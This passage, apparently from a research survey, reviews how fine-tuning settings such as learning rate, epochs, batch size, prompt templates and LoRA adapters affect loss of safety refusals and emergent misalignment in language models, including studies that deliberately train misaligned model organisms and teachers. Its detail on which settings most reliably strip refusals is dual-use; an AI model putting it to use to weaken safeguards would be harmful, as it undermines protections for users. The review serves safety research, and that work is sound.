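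The prompt template also has a large effect. A template is the fixed text around each user message, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's and sometimes a system prompt. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama on the maths problems in GSM8K with five templates. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and six epochs for every template, and repeated each run with three seeds. The average harmfulness rate on DirectHarm4 was 11.00% with a minimal chat template in both training and testing, and 46.42% with the Alpaca-style chat template that Qi's team had used.

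The model was much safer when the team trained with the minimal template and added Meta's safety prompt only at test time. The rate was 1.08%, compared with 18.08% when they used the safety prompt in training as well. The rate also stayed low throughout the six epochs with these mismatched templates. Testing the effect of epochs with only this combination would suggest that longer training is safe, even though the same checkpoints become steadily more harmful when users prompt them with the training template.

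Templates therefore change how much the number of epochs matters. But a mismatch between training and testing templates doesn't explain the flat result on Alpaca, because Qi's team used the same system prompt for both. That is the condition in which Lyu's team saw the harmfulness rate rise.

The remaining possible explanation is overfitting. Some evidence supports the broader idea that fine-tuning on Alpaca makes a model's answers worse. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama on Alpaca at Meta's recommended settings and measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following. The win rate fell from 82.92% to 26.32% with full-weight training and to 26.53% with LoRA. A model that generally writes worse answers may also write harmful answers that miss the top score, even if it refuses less often.

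That decline may have come from Alpaca's weaker answers rather than from overfitting. When the team used Alpaca-GPT4, an improved version of the dataset, the win rate was 73.98% with full-weight training and 70.72% with LoRA. The much smaller drop suggests that Llama had mainly learned to imitate the original dataset's answers, which can happen without overfitting. A model with poor general ability may also still score high on harmfulness. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, trained Llama on ordinary examples with extremely short answers. Its general ability dropped sharply, but the judge still gave it a very high harmfulness score on the one category of requests they tested.

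Testing the overfitting explanation would require measuring refusals and the quality of harmful answers separately at each epoch, which none of these experiments did. If the explanation is right, refusals should keep falling with more epochs on Alpaca while the share of complete harmful answers stays flat or declines. If refusals also stay flat, the loss of safety has stopped. The maths results can't show which of these happened, because Llama was still getting better at maths when its harmfulness rate was rising.

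More epochs add both training steps and repeated passes over the same examples, and only the repetition should cause memorisation. Adding fresh examples instead would increase only the number of steps. Lyu and colleagues had the data for such a comparison, having trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from a larger maths dataset, but they used it to show that their mismatched template was safer at all three sizes.

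On present evidence, training for more epochs will probably reduce safety further when a model is learning a specific task and its harmfulness rate can still rise. Alpaca is an exception, and no explanation for it has been tested. The original finding about 100 harmful examples doesn't conflict with this expectation, because the harmfulness rate in those runs was already near its maximum.

### Learning rate and batch size on selected benign examples

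Guan and colleagues tested whether a few harmless-looking examples account for much of the damage from benign fine-tuning. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly with an outlier-detection score, then trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples. They measured the model's average harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, on the 330 requests that Qi's team had assembled.

The model scored 1.18 before fine-tuning. Training on 100 randomly chosen examples barely changed the score, which was 1.13 with Alpaca and 1.21 with Dolly. Training on the selected examples raised it to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, close to the 3.55 it reached with openly harmful data. In the basic set-up, these runs used five epochs, a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 25 steps. The number of examples and the training settings were the same for random and selected data, so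 the choice of examples produced the difference.

A small random sample can weaken refusals in some models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full-weight training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the share of test requests a model fulfilled from 0% to 54.2%, even though the researchers had picked the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The two results concern different starting models and use different measures, an average score and a rate, so they are compatible. Together, they show that there is no general number of benign examples below which fine-tuning is safe.

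Guan and colleagues next varied the learning rate on their selected examples. Above 5 × 10⁻⁵, harmfulness rose to a plateau. The safety-basin account predicts roughly this shape, but a plateau would also appear under the other accounts once most requests succeed. Guan and colleagues suggested that a low learning rate could be a simple and effective protection. But they reported only harmfulness for these runs, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained at the lower rates still learned anything useful.

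When the researchers varied the number of selected examples, harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and then declined gradually. More examples meant more training steps, so the amount of training can't easily explain the decline. It probably comes from the selection method, because a larger set includes more low-ranked examples, which do little harm. The researchers offer much the same explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dataset size in ordinary fine-tuning, where nobody ranks the examples first.

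In the batch-size test, which used 100 examples and batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. This is the most puzzling result, because smaller batches had generally made the model worse in fine-tuning on Alpaca. If the team kept its usual five epochs, a batch size of 2 gave 250 steps and a batch size of 10 gave 50, so the runs with the most steps were not the most harmful.

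The batch sizes in the two tests overlap only partly, because those on Alpaca ran from 16 to 128. Harmfulness might therefore rise as the batch size shrinks towards 20, then fall as it shrinks further. Another experiment by Guan and colleagues is evidence against this as a general rule. They mixed a small share of the selected examples into 2,000 Dolly examples, trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and found that smaller batches made the model substantially more harmful.

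Very small batches may cause overfitting and worsen the model's answers when a run repeats 100 examples five times, but not when it passes over 2,000 examples once. General-ability scores at each batch size would test this. Without them, we can conclude only that smaller batches are more harmful for some datasets and run lengths but not for others.

The effect of the learning rate can also reverse. In a further experiment, Guan and colleagues first trained Llama on the 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 clinical question-and-answer examples, for one epoch at batch size 16. Higher learning rates made the model safer, with harmfulness scores after the second stage of 3.39 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 3.20 at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.78 at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

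This is probably because later training overwrites earlier changes, whatever they were. A high learning rate tends to damage a safety-trained model's refusals. This model had already lost many of its refusals, so a high learning rate instead damaged the harmful behaviour that had replaced them. That didn't restore the original safety, since a model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31. When the second stage used Dolly, the dataset the selected examples came from, harmfulness declined more gradually as the learning rate rose.

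### Task accuracy and safety

A setting that preserves refusals is of little use if it prevents the model from learning the task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both in *DataRx*. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, code and translation, with learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The higher learning rate substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models and on most tasks. It also improved accuracy on most tasks, so a developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone would tend to choose the less safe model without noticing.

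At the higher learning rate, the average harmfulness rate over the seven tasks and three benchmarks was 20.24% for Llama3, 19.06% for Qwen2.5 and 78.75% for Mistral. Llama3's rate ranged from 13.96% after training on translation to 30.96% after training on GSM8K. Mistral's rate was high largely because the model was already much less safe before fine-tuning, when it complied with 65.5% of the requests in DirectHarm4, compared with 12.75% for Llama3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning made Mistral even less safe, including at the lower learning rate.

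Zhang, Zhou and colleagues contrast these results with those of Eiras and colleagues, who had concluded that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident when they fine-tune for a specific task. They suggest that the earlier experiments may have underestimated the risk by using models with stronger initial safety and conservative learning rates. The comparison of two learning rates makes this explanation credible, because the models and tasks stayed the same, but a direct test would require repeating the earlier experiments at higher rates.

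Whether a learning rate is conservative also depends on the training method. *DataRx* used LoRA with rank 16 and alpha 32. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full-weight training. By that estimate, the higher rate in *DataRx*, 2 × 10⁻⁴, corresponds to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full-weight training, which Meta recommended for Llama-2 and Qi's team used as its standard setting. The lower rate corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. On this rough conversion, the experiment compares a very cautious run with a normal one, and the normal run produced the less safe model.

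Zhang, Zhou and colleagues support their finding by citing *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also found that the learning rate matters but reached a more optimistic conclusion about small ones. Lin's team trained models on medical calculations and on matching products to shopping queries, then tested whether the models could still follow instructions, solve maths problems and write code. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ preserved these general abilities much better than rates such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵, and usually gave similar accuracy on the new task.

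The two findings might differ because the runs lasted for different lengths of time. *DataRx* trained for one epoch, which may be too short for a low learning rate to catch up. Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best score on the new task, so a slow run could be judged at its best point. They also describe exceptions, in which the small learning rate left a noticeable gap in task accuracy or failed to prevent the loss of general abilities. They measured abilities rather than refusals, and the two may respond differently to the same settings.

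Their theoretical analysis helps to separate a real benefit of slow training from a false one. Let Δ be the improvement on the new task and λ the effective size of each step, which shrinks with the learning rate. Under their assumptions, the damage to what the model already did well has an upper limit:

damage ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Lowering the learning rate reduces λ and therefore the second term, so the limit on damage falls even if the model learns just as much. But if the run ends before the model has learned the task, Δ is also smaller, and both terms shrink. Reducing damage by learning less isn't an improvement, since a model that isn't trained at all has a Δ of zero and suffers no damage. The formula concerns how well the model predicts text, so it can't be read as a limit on the harmfulness rate, but researchers who measure refusals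 also confuse the effect of a lower learning rate with the effect of learning less.

Lin and colleagues include a clear case of LoRA learning too little. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it reached an average accuracy of 18% on the medical calculations across three models, compared with 53% for ordinary fine-tuning. This fits LoRA's need for a higher learning rate. Intact refusals in those adapters would have been little evidence of the method's safety. Other abilities also didn't always survive, even though LoRA had learned little. Gemma3-4B's general score was 0.12 with LoRA and 0.67 with ordinary fine-tuning.

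*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) varied the learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B and also found that higher rates can improve performance on the new task but cause substantial losses in earlier abilities. In Qwen2.5 models, the losses in different earlier abilities were highly correlated across training configurations. The paper did not measure refusals, so whether they decline along with the other abilities is an open question.

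To interpret results at a low learning rate, readers need at least the task accuracy alongside the harmfulness rate. If a lower learning rate gives the same accuracy as a higher one but a lower harmfulness rate, it has a real advantage. If it reduces both accuracy and harmfulness, the test has shown only that less training is safer.

How much safety a model loses for a given gain in accuracy depends on the data and the prompts as well as on the learning rate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added safety examples to the task data at a ratio of 1 to 100 and kept the training settings fixed. Llama3's average harmfulness rate fell from 20.24% to 7.50% with randomly chosen examples from the Aegis safety dataset, but rose to 59.23% with random examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, perhaps because BeaverTails contains poor examples. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2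 percentage points. Lyu's templates gave a similar result. The version with a harmfulness rate of 1.08% solved 30.00% of the maths problems, and the version with a rate of 18.08% solved 33.51%.

### When settings interact

A test of one setting gives its effect at the fixed values of all the others. The effect may be quite different elsewhere. Suppose an experimenter obtained the following harmfulness rates, which are invented for illustration:

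| | 1 epoch | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 2% | 5% |
| Higher learning rate | 10% | 60% |

Starting from the top left, changing only the number of epochs raises the rate by 3 points, and changing only the learning rate raises it by 8. Adding both increases to the starting rate predicts 13% when both settings change, but the actual rate is 60%. An experimenter who ran only the two separate tests would report that both settings have small effects, while someone who started from the bottom right would report that both have very large effects.

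Such interactions are likely because the learning rate, epochs and batch size all affect how far the weights move. If refusals drop only after the weights have moved a certain distance, any one setting will seem unimportant in a run that stays well short of that distance or goes well past it. The 100 harmful examples in Qi's experiment were probably past it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, three epochs of identity shifting were too few to reach it, but ten were enough. A finding that the number of epochs matters little may therefore not hold for another learning rate, dataset or model.

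*DataRx* tests only two learning rates, a factor of ten apart. That is enough to show that the higher rate is less safe, but not whether safety declines steadily or drops suddenly as the rate increases. The theories in the previous section differ on this point.

In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* selected the batch size that gave the best combined result for new and old abilities at each learning rate. This shows what a careful developer can achieve at each learning rate, but it doesn't isolate the learning rate's effect, because the batch size, and hence the number of steps, may differ between runs. Qi's test on Alpaca and a test of this kind could rank the same learning rates differently and both be right, because they measure different things.

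Expense is the main obstacle to varying settings together. Four learning rates, four batch sizes and four run lengths make 64 runs, or 192 with three seeds each to allow for chance variation. Lyu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test more settings because one epoch on a reduced version of OpenOrca, a large instruction dataset, took more than 100 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors for a single template, and scoring one model on one benchmark cost more than $5. They chose the learning rate and number of epochs that gave the best maths accuracy with the minimal chat template, and used the same values for the other four templates. Researchers who compare defences have tested more combinations of settings, since a defence that works at only one learning rate offers little protection.

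## Tests that vary one setting: emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on how training settings affect emergent misalignment comes from researchers who needed a reliably misaligned model for other studies, and who raised the learning rate or added epochs when a model didn't misbehave enough. The clearest sweep over learning rates concerns a related effect, in which a model picks up misalignment from a misaligned teacher model.

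### Settings chosen to produce the effect

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) set out to build small open-weight models that show the effect clearly. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study that fault. The team's datasets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Full-weight training of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights produced a misalignment rate of up to 36% in one epoch, while Google's Gemma-3-12B took three epochs to reach 10%.

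Later papers also adjust their settings to the model. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) replicates the team's configuration, with a LoRA rank of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but trains Qwen and Llama models for one epoch and Gemma for three because Gemma is "more resistant". *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains its emergently misaligned models with 7 to 20 billion weights for two epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and those with 70 billion weights for seven epochs at between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. Even at the lowest of these rates, the limit on weight movement would be 1.75 times as high for the 70-billion-weight models as for the smaller ones, given the same data and batch size.

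This is sensible for someone who needs a misaligned model, but it makes models hard to compare. If one model reaches 10% after one epoch and another after three, a table of only the final rates makes them look equally susceptible.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, took the opposite approach and kept the settings fixed. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets for one epoch at 10⁻⁵, then tested each model for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their score is:

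shift = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5 because it is half of the largest possible rise. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220, about the same as Qwen3-8B (0.236) and Qwen3-32B (0.197). It therefore showed no special resistance in this test, although the Qwen models were newer and the questions were different.

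A fixed configuration also has a weakness, because the same learning rate may suit one model and barely affect another. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because its unusual architecture meant their LoRA adapters reached the attention component of only 16 of its 64 layers. Training it at several higher learning rates would help show whether the model resists misalignment or the adapters had little influence on it.

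Turner's team also produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest that LoRA allows, after raising both the learning rate and the LoRA scaling. The rates were 9.5%, 16% and 21.5%, depending on the dataset. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) followed this earlier work and used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and an alpha of 256 for its rank-1 adapter. For rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices, it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and an alpha of 64.

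If the software divides alpha by the rank, the rank-1 adapter's change would be scaled by a factor 8 times as large as each rank-32 adapter's. If it divides by the square root of the rank, the factor would be only 1.4 times as large. The rank-1 results show that a tiny adapter can produce emergent misalignment if its updates are large enough. They can't show how much adapter size matters, because the learning rate, the scaling and the number of adapted matrices also changed.

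Rao and colleagues obtained broad misalignment with both set-ups when they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Their paper lists a batch size of 2 but equates 5 steps with 40 examples, which implies 8 examples per update. The software probably added up the gradients from four batches of 2 before each update, a common way to save memory called gradient accumulation. One pass over the 6,000 examples then takes 750 steps, not the 3,000 a reader would calculate from the listed batch size.

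In the same experiments, longer answers in one dataset could change the result even when the number of steps and all other settings were identical. The team trained a model alternately on risky and safe advice to see how easily it switched. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign it, and further training on risky advice failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the realigned model.

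### A learning-rate sweep with a misaligned teacher

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* contains a sweep over six learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, for subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's traits from training data that don't openly show them. The sweep does not cover ordinary fine-tuning on bad answers, for which the researchers used one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ throughout.

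The researchers created misaligned teachers by fine-tuning models on bad answers. Each teacher's bad answers covered one subject (medicine, sports or finance) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). The students started from the same original models as the teachers. The researchers compared three ways of passing on the teacher's behaviour, using 240 prompts unrelated to the teacher's bad answers and about five responses to each prompt.

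In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes the responses and the student learns to reproduce them with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Before training, a judge model removed responses that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence, so the student's training data contained no openly misaligned answers.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given to each token. Training tries to minimise the following sum, averaged over the student's own responses:

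Σ [log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)]

The student is never trained on text that the teacher wrote. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The token adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the sum, and training makes the student less likely to produce it. If the teacher instead gives it 0.8, the token adds about −0.5, and training tends to make the student more likely to produce it.

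The remaining method, off-policy distillation, uses the teacher's filtered responses but trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher chose.

The table gives the average misalignment rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of each epoch, at the best learning rate for each method.

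| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Off-policy distillation | 40.2% | 43.0% | 43.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning had nearly its full effect after one epoch, while on-policy distillation gained another 7.4 points on average by the third. An experiment that stopped after one epoch would have found a gap of 2.9 points between the two methods, rather than the 8.7 points found after three. The gain from on-policy distillation also varied widely by task. Its rate rose from 44.9% to 59.0% over the three epochs when the teachers were misaligned on tutoring, but only from 18.1% to 19.1% when they were misaligned on summarisation.

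The small gain for supervised fine-tuning, 1.6 points from epoch 1 to epoch 3, may not be real. Another table in the same paper gives an average of 29.8% for the same model and method. That is 3.7 points below the final figure here, a difference more than twice the size of the gain.

The researchers report that results were "largely robust" across learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, a 30-fold range that covers four of the six values they tried. They don't give the results at each value, so a reader can't tell how much variation they counted as robust, or what happened at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. The lowest learning rate may have trained the student models too little and the highest may have damaged them, but this is a guess.

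### Why some tests find a flat range

Other experiments have found that the learning rate has a large effect. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment in GPT-4o by reducing it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, however, changed the learning schedule and saw little difference beyond what the training loss already explained. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differ in several ways that affect how much a setting can change the results.

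In on-policy distillation, the loss can't fall any further once the student's predictions match the teacher's, so a higher learning rate can get the student there sooner but can't push it much past the teacher. The Llama teachers had an average misalignment rate of 52.1%, and the on-policy students had closed most of the gap to that rate by the third epoch. Fine-tuning directly on bad answers doesn't place a similar limit on how the model behaves outside its training data.

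The runs are also long enough to make a flat result more likely. With 1,200 responses, a batch size of 8 and three epochs, a student trains for up to 450 steps. Ignoring the learning rate schedule, a run at 10⁻⁴ reaches the same summed learning rate in 45 steps as a run at 10⁻⁵ does in 450. If both end with similar misalignment rates, the run at 10⁻⁴ may have completed most of its change in the first tenth of training, which measurements at the end of each epoch would not show.

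The same paper has an extreme example of fast saturation. The researchers built an artificial language and pretrained a small GPT-2 model on two valid kinds of answer, then taught it to give only the kind they labelled aligned. Ten updates of 16 examples each on the other kind made the model give those answers between 84% and 93% of the time on the trained task, even in domains outside the fine-tuning data. The switch was unusually easy because the model had already learned both kinds of answer in pretraining.

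Extra training may bring misalignment back after a defence has suppressed it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a penalty that discourages the model from strengthening a small set of internal features linked to misalignment. This cut misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad training data, but it returned when they fine-tuned for longer. They also changed the learning rate and schedule for the longer runs, so the extra epochs may not be the only cause.

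Some datasets transmit little misalignment however long the training lasts. In the teacher experiments, the researchers compared their 240 prompts with 7,500 maths problems at the same learning rate and batch size. The maths runs took about twice as many steps, yet supervised fine-tuning gave Llama students a misalignment rate of 25.6%, compared with 57.6% on the original prompts. With on-policy distillation, the rates were 24.5% on the maths problems and 67.2% on the original prompts. A sweep on the maths data would therefore probably show a flatter curve, with much lower misalignment rates.

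The format of the examples matters as well as their content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code-completion tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the meaning the same. The advice format produced more misalignment than the code format, by 52.5% on average. They suggest that advice resembles the standard test questions more closely than code does.

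Li and colleagues did not test the effect of training settings. Every learning rate they list is 10⁻⁵, but the number of epochs varies with the dataset. They trained all their insecure-code models for one epoch and all but one of their advice models for three. Comparing these models' misalignment rates directly would mix the effect of the data with the effect of longer training.

**The adapter.** The rank-1 experiments suggest that a smaller adapter usually needs stronger training settings, so the learning rate may matter most over a higher range for smaller adapters. The teacher experiments can't test this because they all used rank 32. Runs with the same learning rate can also differ in how strongly they train the model. Li's team trained all the weights at 10⁻⁵, and Domingues and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at the same rate. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full training,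 so the LoRA runs would normally train the model less strongly. However, Domingues and colleagues also divided alpha by the square root of the rank, which offsets much of the difference.

Li's team also measured how closely test prompts resemble the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they recorded the original model's internal activations and calculated their distance from the average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

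The correlation is strong partly because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and because their main figures use the layer with the best correlation in each model. The judge's scores also had only a moderate rank correlation (0.60) with a human's. But the pattern appeared across many layers and in all 12 combinations, so the direction of the effect looks reliable.

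If closeness to the training data matters this much, the misalignment rate could stay flat or rise steeply over the same learning-rate sweep, depending on the test questions. On questions close to the training data, the rate may reach its maximum even at a low learning rate, while on more distant questions it may keep rising with the learning rate. The test questions in the teacher experiments covered the same three subjects and four tasks that the researchers used to misalign the teachers, which may have contributed to the flat range. Scoring near and distant questions separately at each learning rate would test this explanation.

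Questions can also miss an effect because they don't closely test the behaviour that changed. Domingues and colleagues asked their models the eight questions from the original experiment as well as their own. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on one set of wrong maths answers both had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions. Yet the insecure-code models had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination and the maths models by 0.31 on deception. An experimenter who varied the learning rate and used only those eight questions might measure zero misalignment at every setting while other behaviour got worse.

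### How the coherence filter distorts results at high learning rates

When a high learning rate makes a model less coherent, fewer of its answers pass the coherence filter and get scored. Domingues and colleagues saw coherence fall in all eight of their models even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23.0 for Ministral-3-14B. The researchers warn that the remaining answers may be a skewed sample.

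Researchers also calculate the misalignment rate in different ways. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) removes answers with a coherence score of 50 or less and calculates the rate among the rest. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also counts an answer as misaligned only if its coherence score is above 50, but keeps incoherent answers in the total. If *c* is the share of answers that are coherent and *m* is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned, the first calculation gives *m* and the second gives *c* × *m*.

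The invented figures below show how this could affect a sweep with 400 answers per model. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the coherent-only rate, assuming the answers are independent.

| Learning rate | Coherent answers | Rate among coherent answers | Standard error (points) | Rate among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 1.5 | 9.8% |
| Medium | 90% | 25% | 2.3 | 22.5% |
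| High | 60% | 30% | 3.0 | 18.0% |
| Very high | 20% | 30% | 5.1 | 6.0% |

As the learning rate increases, the misalignment rate among coherent answers rises and then levels off. Among all answers, it peaks at the medium learning rate and then falls below its starting value. By the highest learning rate, the model has mostly stopped making sense, so a reader could mistake the plateau for saturation and the drop for a return to safety. The coherent-only rate is also less stable there because it is based on only 80 answers.

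Published misalignment rates also depend on whether incoherent answers are included in the total. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on two sets of odd but harmless preferences and collected 1,200 answers for each. With one set, 54 of the 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88%). With the other, 47 of 1,039 were (4.52%). Dividing by all 1,200 answers instead gives 4.5% and 3.9%. The gap shrinks from 1.36 points to about 0.6, so more than half of it comes from the difference in coherence.

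The filter can also change the rate by removing misaligned answers more or less often than aligned ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers are misaligned, and that a higher learning rate makes half of the misaligned answers incoherent but only a fifth of the aligned ones. The filter leaves 150 misaligned and 560 aligned answers, so the rate falls from 30% to 21% even though the model has become no safer. If the damage instead falls mainly on aligned answers, the rate rises. Readers can't tell which of these has happened from the share of coherent answers alone.

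A stricter coherence cut-off doesn't necessarily help. Dubiński and colleagues raised theirs from 50 to 99 in one group of tests to keep only clearly coherent answers. This removes more borderline cases, but in a learning-rate sweep it would also discard the most answers at the rates that do the most damage.

Domingues and colleagues therefore measured general ability separately, with tests of science knowledge, maths and instruction following that need no judge. They flagged any model that lost more than 5 percentage points while becoming more misaligned. Ministral-3-14B, the most misaligned model, lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be a loss of competence. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but its misalignment score was only 0.217. Qwen3-8B's coherence fell the most, yet its general ability rose by 1 point. An experimenter who tracks only coherence or only ability across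 a sweep could miss damage that the other would reveal.

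## Measurements at successive checkpoints: when misalignment appears during training

Most of the experiments so far measured models only after training had ended, so they don't show whether misalignment builds up from the first step or appears only once the model has learned its task. If it appears late, a developer could keep an earlier checkpoint that does the task without misbehaving elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein make the most detailed case that this kind of early stopping works.

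### Which models became misaligned

They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 4 to 671 billion weights. Each run lasted 43 steps, and they repeated almost all of the runs with a second seed. The gap in the table below is how many points lower a model scored for alignment, on their scale from 0 to 10, after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. A gap counts as misalignment only if it is statistically significant (p < 0.05), where p is the probability of a gap at least this far from zero if the two models were equally aligned. Five models had a significant gap with at least one seed.

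| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned on both seeds. Six other models were misaligned on neither seed, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed, showed no effect.

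Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that model size predicts misalignment. The correlation between size and gap was 0.67 across the 12 models and GPT-4o, for which they used an outside estimate of 200 billion weights. They also suggest a size threshold, because consistent misalignment appeared only above 200 billion weights.

The size threshold depends on one borderline p-value. Llama-3.1-70B had an average gap of 1.53, larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.12, but it counts as inconsistent because one of its p-values was 0.051. If that p-value had been 0.049, the threshold would have dropped to 70 billion parameters. Size also can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74 while DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has the same number of parameters but lacks the later training as an assistant, had a gap of 1.82. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's learning rate by a scaling rule, so the size result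 still needs to be tested with the learning rate retuned for each model.

A small gap after 43 steps doesn't show that a model would remain unaffected by longer training. The original GPT-4o run took about 1,500 steps. If misalignment appears late, as Schreiber and Goldstein argue, training may have ended before it appeared in some of the unaffected models.

Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60). But starting alignment didn't predict the difference between the effects of training on insecure and secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models may therefore be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

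### Early stopping with insecure code

Seven runs ended with a significant gap. For each one, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the final checkpoint to the latest one without a significant gap, which they called safe. They then calculated how much of the task the model had learned by that point. If S is the model's code-security score on held-out tasks, which falls as it learns to write insecure code, then:

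task progress = (S at start − S at checkpoint) ÷ (S at start − S at end)

For example, if the score falls from 90 to 20 over the whole run and is 25 at some checkpoint, task progress at that checkpoint is 93%.

| Run | Latest safe step (of 40) | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
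| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 32 | 100.0% |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by the safe checkpoint, and the average was 93%. DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the best evidence because its final gaps were large. In its first run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8, by which time the model had learned most of the task, and then grew sharply.

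The steps at which misalignment appeared are approximate. Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every 5 steps, but the safe steps in the table are all multiples of 4.

Training on insecure code also misaligned GPT-4o, though less than in the original experiment by Betley and colleagues. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 20% in that experiment and 0.2% after training on secure code. It still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% after secure code, which is further evidence that emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals are separate effects.

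Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get intermediate checkpoints from OpenAI's service. They tried to imitate them by fine-tuning on successive portions of the data, but small portions had no measurable effect and large ones skipped past the point where misalignment appeared. They then trained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The gap fell 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

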